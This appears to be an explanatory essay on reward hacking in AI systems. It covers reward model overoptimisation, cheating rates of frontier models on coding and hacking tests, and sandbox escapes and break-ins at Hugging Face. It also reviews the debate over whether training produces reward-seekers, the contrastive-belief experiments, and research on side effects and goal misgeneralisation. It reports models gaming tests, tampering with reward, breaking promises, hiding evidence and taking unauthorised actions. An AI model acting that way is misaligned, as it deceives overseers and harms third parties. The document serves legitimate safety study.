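Here α reflects how much true quality the optimisation gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to 0 when d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the score peaks at about 150 answers per prompt and returns to 0 at about 24 million.

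The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, contrary to what one would expect if stronger systems always found more loopholes.

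Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Theorists are still working on the practical question of how far to let a model move for a given number of comparisons, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses.

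So the lesson of the boat carried over to RLHF, with a turning point that could be measured. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. Their experiment also left out mistakes by the people who supply the comparisons, and they gave the robot hand as an example of such mistakes.

### Cheating in coding and security tests

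The early cases became more directly relevant when developers moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a test suite, like a game score, is a program that gives reward whenever its conditions are met. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported the first widely read measurements. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3's ability to read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench contributed to the difference. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that disabled part of the timing, then found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed.

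The UK's AI Security Institute checks for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model must find a hidden string by a permitted route. It defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope. Every model it had checked by July 2026 had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Evaluator | Model | Tasks | Runs with cheating |
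|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | HCAST | 0.7% |
| METR | o3 | One RE-Bench task | All |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | Hacking | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | 12.6% |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 11.4% |
| AISI | Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking | 9.1% |
| AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | 7.8% |

The two evaluators' figures are not comparable because their tasks and definitions differ, and because a test of hacking encourages unconventional solutions. In AISI's tests, the rate does not rise or fall steadily from one GPT model to the next.

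Cheating has nevertheless become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR normally reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes successfully half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

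*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The paper treats this gap as a measure of specification gaming. The gap may also partly reflect ordinary incompetence, since smaller models had larger gaps, and a program can fail when its features interact even if the agent didn't try to game the tests.

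The evidence in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) is harder to dismiss. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult repair tasks from large open-source projects, three times each. The projects had long since fixed these faults, but Gui had removed every later version from the environment and cut off the network, so the models could not find the fixes. Nearly every model looked for them anyway. The models usually began with honest work and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history and then the rest of the machine. More models tended to look for existing fixes on harder tasks.

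An engineer who found an existing fix at work would use it, so some of this searching counts as cheating only under the rules of the test. But one model reasoned explicitly that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might have been left behind. Gui interprets the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. Unlike the boat, which circled in a lagoon where circling earned points, these models searched for an answer that was not available in their test.

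Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with only one kind of suspicious action recorded by Gui, on a task where inspecting installed packages was a reasonable part of the job. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's models, which had some of the highest cheating rates elsewhere, because they were not compatible with the test software.

The old warning about security holes came true in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it had been testing two of its models' hacking ability, with some of their usual refusals reduced, when they broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. The models then broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed the test's solutions. Two weeks later, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that outside testers had also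 seen models try to compromise third parties' systems, sometimes successfully.

### The gridworlds, rewritten as text

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the old cases carry over to language models. They reused the old environments, converting all nine AI Safety Gridworlds into text. At each step, the model receives the grid as a block of characters, along with its last few moves, and replies with its reasoning and one of four directions. The prompt does not mention a goal or a reward, or explain the symbols.

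They first ran four existing models for 100 episodes of at most 50 steps on each grid. The table shows the results for two of the models on four grids where the visible reward differs from the hidden score.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini: visible | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
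| Tomato watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Off switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

The boat race is a small version of CoastRunners. Arrow tiles around its track give reward. In one episode, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a tile from about step 36 onwards, and continued even after writing that it was oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task. This half of the study does not support so broad a conclusion, since a model that never sees a reward can hardly exploit it. In the absent supervisor grid, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present. All four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not exploiting the absence. In the tomato grid, the models were not told that the symbols were tomatoes, so they could not apply anything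 they had read about gardening. The high hidden score on the off switch was also accidental, because Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it and concluded that it had collected the item. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps of the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

The training experiments are better evidence. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward of four grids. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training on the boat race, the two largest earned a visible reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, with a hidden score near 0, so training created the gap between the two measures, as it had in 2017.

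Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 by completing laps, so the loop in this grid was no better than completing laps, only easier to find. GRPO can reinforce only what a model already sometimes does, and Çağatan and Zhao report that the trained models never tried a lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut in the absent supervisor grid but did not prevent it. A longer record of past moves, step-by-step credit and a bonus for randomness didn't help either.

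On another grid, an island surrounded by water, most of the models learned to walk into the water. They apparently mistook it for the goal, and drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering. Training did work on a grid that tests whether an agent can cope with a changed layout. On that grid, the visible reward and the hidden score are the same.

Language models therefore cheat under the same conditions as simulated robots and game players did, when the reward is flawed and the input doesn't show what the designer wanted. Coding agents normally have written instructions, so their cheating is harder to explain this way.

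### Does each training signal have its own kind of misbehaviour?

In August 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a four-part classification based on the idea that how a language model misbehaves depends on the signal that trained it.

| Training signal | Expected misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Any human vice found in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
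| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| An automatic check | Ruthless literalism, like a genie granting a wish | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Approval from another language model | Trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Models that overstate their success on hard tasks |

He expects more of each misbehaviour as developers rely more on the corresponding signal, and a mixture where they combine several.

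The part about automatic checks fits the cases well. The boat's game score was an automatic check, as were the rewards in the gridworlds and the tests that o3 defeated. The Qwen2.5 experiments support it most directly, because they measured the same models before and after training on a single known signal.

Human approval fits Byrnes's scheme less neatly. The robot hand learned from people's judgements and produced an illusion, which looks more like the trickery expected when the judge is an AI. OpenAI's early summarisers copied whole sentences because hurried labellers could check those easily, which wasn't flattery either. Byrnes allows that some failures under human approval may be better described as seeking apparent success. If so, what the judge can't see matters more than whether the judge is a person or a model, and flattery is a special case in which the model exploits the user's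 own opinion.

The classification is also hard to test on commercial models, which learn from all four signals in proportions that developers don't publish. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly cheated in Gui's tasks, although automatic checks are a standard part of training coding models. Byrnes is surely right that other factors can reduce or worsen each problem, so the signal alone doesn't predict how a particular model will behave. The classification is most useful as a guide to where to look for problems.

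### Cheating with the instructions understood

The agent controlling the boat had no concept of a race, and the remedies OpenAI proposed in 2016 followed from this. The agent could learn from human demonstrations, receive human feedback, or train on many games until it acquired a "common sense" notion of what a game is for. Language models have since had all three in some form. They have learned from vast amounts of human writing, people have rated their answers, and they can explain what a race is for.

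Language models can cheat even when they can tell that it goes against the user's intention. After o3 planned to return the scorer's own answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Because o3 gave these answers afterwards, they don't prove that the same judgement played any part in its decision. But OpenAI also let METR examine some of o3's private reasoning, and in the flagged passages o3 discussed the cheating in much the same terms as in its output.

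o3 also cheated when its instructions were clear. On one task, METR added requests to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, with 20 runs for each version, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of them. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real consequences. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task, but in three of ten with an added instruction more specific to the situation. Wording can therefore make a difference, though general clarifications made none. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they were paid more for higher scores.

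The early examples predicted that language models would cheat and showed the cause: training reinforces whatever scores well. But they were misleading about the remedy, because they made cheating look like a misunderstanding. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on that reading when they argued that an agent with common sense would not flip the brick. A model can understand that the brick should go on top and still flip it, if training rewarded flipping. Whether such a model wants the reward or has only acquired a habit is a separate question.

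Cheating is also harder to detect when the model understands what it is doing. The boat circled in full view, and anyone who watched the robot hand from another angle would have seen the gap between the hand and the object. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

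## Does a model trained on reward come to pursue the reward?

When a language model cheats on a test, it may be repeating something that worked in training, or working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Writers on AI risk predicted the second behavior long before any language model had cheated, and they expected it to have much worse consequences than a faked test result.

### From maximising reward to seizing it

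Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, so a better search should come closer to a policy that does whatever earns the most. A simple robot arm rewarded for lifting cups does this by lifting cups. A far more capable agent could earn more by taking over the circuit or file that produces the reward and setting the reward as high as it will go. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off or restoring the old setting. This takeover is the extreme case of reward tampering. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) thought it plausible that a model seeking high reward within an episode would attempt it if that earned more.

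The argument takes from Sutton and Barto's textbook the idea that maximising reward is the agent's "sole objective", but drops their condition that the agent cannot control the reward. It works for an agent defined as a reward maximiser. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Whether training a neural network produces anything like AIXI is a separate question that depends on how rewards change the network.

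### What one update does

Take a policy with a single adjustable number, w, and two possible responses to a failing test. It can repair the program, or it can write the expected answer into the code. Let w be the log-odds of writing in the answer. If the policy does this 10% of the time, w is log(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. After an attempt in which it wrote in the answer, the policy-gradient update is

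w ← w + η · r · (1 − 0.10)

where r is the reward, η is the step size, and the last factor is the slope of the log-probability. With η = 1 and a reward of 1, w rises to −1.30 and the probability of writing in the answer rises to 0.21. A reward of 2 would raise it to 0.40, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 0.10.

The reward is only a multiplier here. It determines how far w moves, and the updated policy contains the new w but no record of r. The next time a test fails, the policy's action depends on w, so an engineer could delete the grading program after the update without changing the policy's behavior. A language model has billions of weights instead of one, but the reward enters the update in the same way.

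This shows that a network doesn't need to represent reward, but leaves open whether it can. Suppose a language model writes "the grader only checks these three cases" in its reasoning and then hard-codes the answer. Those words are part of the output, so a positive reward makes them more likely, just as it reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution. Training can reinforce reasoning about the grader wherever the model already produces it and a good score follows.

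Some systems do choose actions by reward, as the textbook's noughts-and-crosses player does. A chatbot that uses best-of-n sampling also maximises a reward when it runs, because the reward model is part of the system.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

In the influential essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

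His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes how it behaves. It could press the button itself, but that would only train it to press buttons. A robot that already tries to keep floors clean has no reason to want that, just as a person who loves their dog has a reason to avoid a drug that would make them stop caring about it.

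Turner argues that training can select a policy for high reward without making it pursue reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not spend their lives maximising how many they have. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours "get reward", "reach the goal" and "reach red things" equally.

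Turner also considers the theorems that guarantee an optimal policy. By Bellman's calculation, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is 300 steps away is worth about 49 now, so an agent that has computed all its values will pass up a nearby reward of 1 to pursue the distant one. In Turner's example, the agent crosses the world to take cocaine. But these guarantees apply to an agent that learns from experience only if it keeps trying every action, and a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. If an agent never takes the drug or presses the reward button, it never receives the reward that would lead it to do so again.

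Turner concluded that tampering had never been a likely result of reinforcement learning without a specific account of how thoughts about reward would become dominant. He advised researchers to stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and instead study which habits of thought a given reward builds. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, and in September 2023 he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

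A footnote in the essay partly undercuts its reassuring conclusion. In it, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the robot's values. Pope considers this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the trainer would lose control of the button in either case.

### What the critics said

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably do not purely optimise anything. But he expected that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, and that training will favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought agents could end up aiming at the task instead only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong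 condition".

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks, and on 50 of them the tests reject correct work but accept something else. A model that always does the task properly can pass at most 950. A model that aims to pass the tests can pass all 1,000. If every test were sound, both would pass 1,000 and training would not favor either. Christiano's argument therefore depends on errors in the reward, which are common. It also implies that reward-seeking should grow as training continues on imperfect checks, a prediction that Turner's account lacks.

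In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes defended a weaker claim than Turner's, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, reward and task completion go together, so an agent may come to value either or both. If it comes to value the task, and then understands its own situation well enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values.

Other critics said the point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and others, had separated the training objective from whatever objective the trained system ends up with. Hubinger replied to Turner that the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knew how to produce an agent that optimises a specified reward. He added that many alignment researchers used to miss this, but most serious ones no longer did. Van Merwijk thought the paper entirely contained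 the essay's basic idea. Turner answered that the paper still called the reward an objective, whereas he thought it was only a schedule of reinforcement. Van Merwijk considered this difference a matter of terminology.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had come to a similar view earlier, but he thought Turner put it far too strongly and overestimated how many people had made the mistake, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. Turner replied that people who accepted the point when asked still reasoned about AI risk as though they had never heard it.

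The question of who saw it first has little bearing on whether it is right. Christiano's objection does, though it doesn't establish that training will produce a reward-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why. Several quite different sets of motives can earn the maximum reward, so the reward can't tell them apart. Three models could each pass all 1,000 programming tasks:

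- A reward-seeker works out what each test checks and satisfies it.
- A schemer has some long-term aim of its own and passes the tests so that developers will keep it and deploy it.
- A model with a "kludge" of motives does honest work on the 950 sound tasks and has a separate trick for each kind of faulty test.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that the kludge of tricks will last. A model that relies on such tricks has none for an unfamiliar training environment, while a model that tries to work out what the grader rewards can often do so, and training therefore strengthens this more general motive. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few tricks may be enough. Training also stops well short of the maximum reward, so the model's dispositions after pretraining still matter a good deal.

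### Turner's reassessment

Once cheating by language models had become common, people asked Turner whether it refuted his essay. He answered in December 2025 that it didn't, because hard-coding the answers to a test is specification gaming, whereas his essay was about systems that value the reward signal itself. He still held that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers, and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals.

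But he now considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, and he withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent acquires other values early in training, before it has any concept of reward, and that the concept forms too late for reward to become its main goal. A language model, however, is pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. It may therefore already think about reward in the first episode of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen that tendency.

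Turner said he made the error because he did not yet understand language models deeply and was most comfortable picturing a robot with a "+1 reward" button. He had warned in the original essay that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. While criticising one assumption from robotics, he had relied on another, that the learner starts without knowledge.

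Turner cited an Anthropic experiment as evidence that models seldom tamper with reward. He said Claude modified its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, but this figure is too low. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then let it see and edit the code that computed its own reward. It overwrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In 7 of those, a count close to Turner's, it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change.

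Tampering was still rare, at 0.14%, which supports him. But a comparison model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Rewarding the model for milder gaming had made a few cases of tampering possible, although no one had rewarded it for tampering.

Turner also said that to prove him wrong, a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would have to choose a higher reward signal over a completed task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the signal itself. This is a fair test of the 2022 essay but a poor test of safety, because a model could do a lot of harm by satisfying a faulty grader without trying to influence the reward signal.

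### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The best evidence on reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a paper published by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the experiment changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

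Stating a belief about the grader in the prompt does not work well, because models recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. The team instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treat a claim about the grader as true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

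A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may simply have inferred that users like it too. So the team trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader favours style *f* and that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

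grader gap = rate of f when the grader favours it − rate of f when the grader favours the opposite

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The team applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities. None of these checkpoints had received safety training, so they are not the o3 that customers used. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law.

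The team then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, a model needs a restricted tool to finish its work, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Between an earlier checkpoint and a late one, the rate at which the first copy broke its promise rose from 40% to 87%, while the second copy's rate fell from 24% to 9%. A second task, in which a model has to falsify reports to avoid a bad outcome, showed the same pattern.

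The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, which means that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about grading.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. In addition, they tested versions of both that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained with faulty checks until the models learned to edit the test files. None of the invented documents mentioned editing the test files.

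| Model | Behaviour measured | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|
| o3, earlier checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 points |
| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Coding style | 33 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat | Coding style | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Coding style | 2 points |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to cheat | Coding style | 15 points |

Training that rewarded cheating thus made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to a grader's preference about something unrelated to cheating. Redwood had independently reported that training had a weaker effect on the Kimi model, which is consistent with the smaller increase in that model's responsiveness.

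To check the method, the team trained three more copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to the user, even for the copy trained to please users. The team attributes this partly to weak training of that copy and partly to the fact that the original model already leaned towards the grader.

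The result has other limits. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and it was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. The team checked whether the rise came from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found that neither accounts for it. The flat results for other pairs are weaker support than they look, since a model indifferent between users and European law would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Because the team had to adjust its documents extensively to get reliable results, a small gap in a new model could just mean that the documents had not worked.

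Even so, the trend is what Christiano's argument predicts. The trend doesn't meet Turner's criteria, because the models followed the grader's preferences and did not interfere with the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly, to cover graders in evaluations and monitors after release as well as rewards in training. Their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

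Other evidence shows that a network can learn to represent its grader, though the update rule doesn't require it to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, increasingly so as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation.

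### Pursuit or habit?

Researchers still disagree about how much of this counts as pursuit. A habit is a response that training has tied to a cue, and it continues after it stops being useful, whereas a model pursuing reward would change its behavior if it learned that the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues themselves note that a model could learn to always skip difficult tests without reasoning about reward.

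Those who favour habits point to everyday use. People discuss software design with these models for hours, with no hidden answer and no score, and get useful help. A model that pursued a score everywhere would waste much of that time looking for a grader. The faults users notice also look rather mechanical. Some models keep using stock phrases after agreeing that a user's objection to them is fair. This persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because users may dislike phrases that a grader in training rewarded, and a model pursuing that grader's approval might keep using them too.

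Other cases point the other way, because the models changed their methods as obstacles appeared. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers had to combine several attacks, which no fixed response could have done. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes an intermediate position, describing current misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like that of a system that aims to perform well in training and evaluations. An earlier Redwood essay, *Fitness-Seekers*, warned that reward in the current episode is only one such aim, and that several similar ones are at least as plausible.

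A model's written reasoning can't settle whether it pursues the reward. "This will get a higher reward" may express a motive, or it may be a loose way of saying "this will work". Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, show how much stated reasons can depend on earlier training. They rewarded a small model, gpt-oss-20b, for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Its rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82%, but barely changed for the same requests in plain language. Versions that had first learned a written set of rules ended up giving harmful answers about as often. In 92% of those cases, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model.

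Their result is also a clear example of a habit tied to a cue, although the training required that tie by penalising harmful answers to the plain requests. Reminding the models of their rules did not bring the rate back close to its old level.

Separating the two explanations requires changing the cue and the belief independently:

| | Situation resembles training | Situation is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
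| Model believes the grader rewards the behaviour | Habit and pursuit both predict it | Only pursuit predicts it |
| Model believes the grader penalises the behaviour | Only habit predicts it | Neither predicts it |

The promise-breaking experiment, which bears on the left-hand column, kept the task the same but changed the model's belief, and the rate of promise-breaking fell from 87% to 9%. A fixed habit of finishing the task at any cost would have kept the rate high, so pursuit is the better explanation for this behaviour in this late checkpoint. One of the team's published transcripts suggests a less deliberate form of pursuit. The model recalls which quotation marks the grader prefers but never recalls that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore arise because the grader is the first thing the model thinks of, rather than because the model decides to prioritise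 it.

There is much less evidence for the right-hand column, because Højmark and colleagues relied mostly on short programming tasks, where models get the most training with automatic checks. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model could pursue the grader's approval in a coding test but show only habits left over from training in conversation. Researchers could test this by giving the two copies opposite beliefs about how a grader scores condolence letters, then asking each copy to write one.

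## What changes when the learner already knows about the world?

Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about a grader by training them on documents. This worked because the model already knew what graders, users and companies are. The experiment would be impossible with a robot arm whose policy starts from random weights, because that policy has no such beliefs and has to learn everything from the reward. Researchers who had that kind of learner in mind spent several years on a problem that pretraining has since changed greatly, and they also found one that has become harder to fix.

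### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Suppose the robot gets 20 points for carrying a cup across the room and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 8 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 12 and spares it. The direct route scores 12 points and the detour scores 8, so training favours breaking the vase. The reward includes no penalty for the damage, and a robot with no other source of information cannot know that anyone would mind.

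The designer could subtract 10 points for a broken vase, which would cut the direct route's score to 2. But a house also contains laptops, pets and carpets, and no designer can list everything a robot shouldn't ruin. From about 2018, several groups looked for a general penalty that would protect things the designer hadn't listed.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They compare the state s that the robot has produced with a baseline state b, in which it did nothing:

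penalty = average over all states x of max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x))

where R(s, x) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. Moving a chair costs almost nothing, because the robot can move it back. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. If half of all states contain an intact vase, and the robot could easily have reached them from the baseline, the penalty is 0.5. With a weight of 20, charged once, that takes 10 points off the direct route, and the designer never had to mention vases.

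The choice of baseline strongly affects the robot's behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot near a sushi conveyor belt loses points when a diner eats the sushi, because that can't be undone, so it scores better by taking the dish away. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for lifting a vase off a moving belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that one step.

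Alex Turner and colleagues took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalising any action that changed how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. This produced cautious behaviour in small grids, even when they generated the other goals at random. Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to infer people's actual preferences in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking around it, so a robot can infer that they care about it.

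Text contains far more evidence of what people value than a room does. A language model has read about heirlooms, breakages and apologies, so if somebody asks it to plan a route across a living room, it will go around the vase without a penalty term. Much of this work was motivated by the difficulty of telling a machine what not to ruin, which has mostly disappeared for models of current ability.

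Researchers disagree about how much this prior knowledge matters for alignment. Some critics argue that building a robot that cleaned a room well, broke nothing and let people switch it off would have solved a substantial part of what the field used to call the alignment problem, and that the field has been slow to admit it. Others reply that avoiding a vase was a toy example, and that a method that protects vases may fail on systems far more capable than people. The critics have a point about the published record, because those papers present the difficulty of specifying such preferences as a real obstacle, not as a warm-up exercise. But someone can be optimistic about today's models and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried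 about future ones.

An older reply doesn't depend on superhuman ability. Nate Soares wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* (2014) that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Knowing that people value the vase affects what a system does only if something in the system uses that knowledge to choose actions.

Real incidents have since confirmed this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a contractor's misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. In a fourth case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.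 Anthropic blames both its own operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The same description fits the robot that breaks the vase, but unlike the robot, these models could have explained why people object to break-ins.

The blank-slate assumption, that an agent starts with no knowledge of the world, misled researchers about where the difficulty lay, so they put effort into making agents notice damage. The underlying incentive problem was real, because an automatic check that scores only the task doesn't penalize damage elsewhere.

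### The coin

A second result from blank-slate agents has held up better. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. Collecting the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

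In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, and the agent learned to go right, probably because that was easier. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from specification gaming because the reward was correct throughout. Under their formal definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour there is more probable assuming it is optimising some reward function than assuming it is an unoptimised mechanism. The second condition excludes agents that are simply incompetent in the new setting, such as those that fall into pits.

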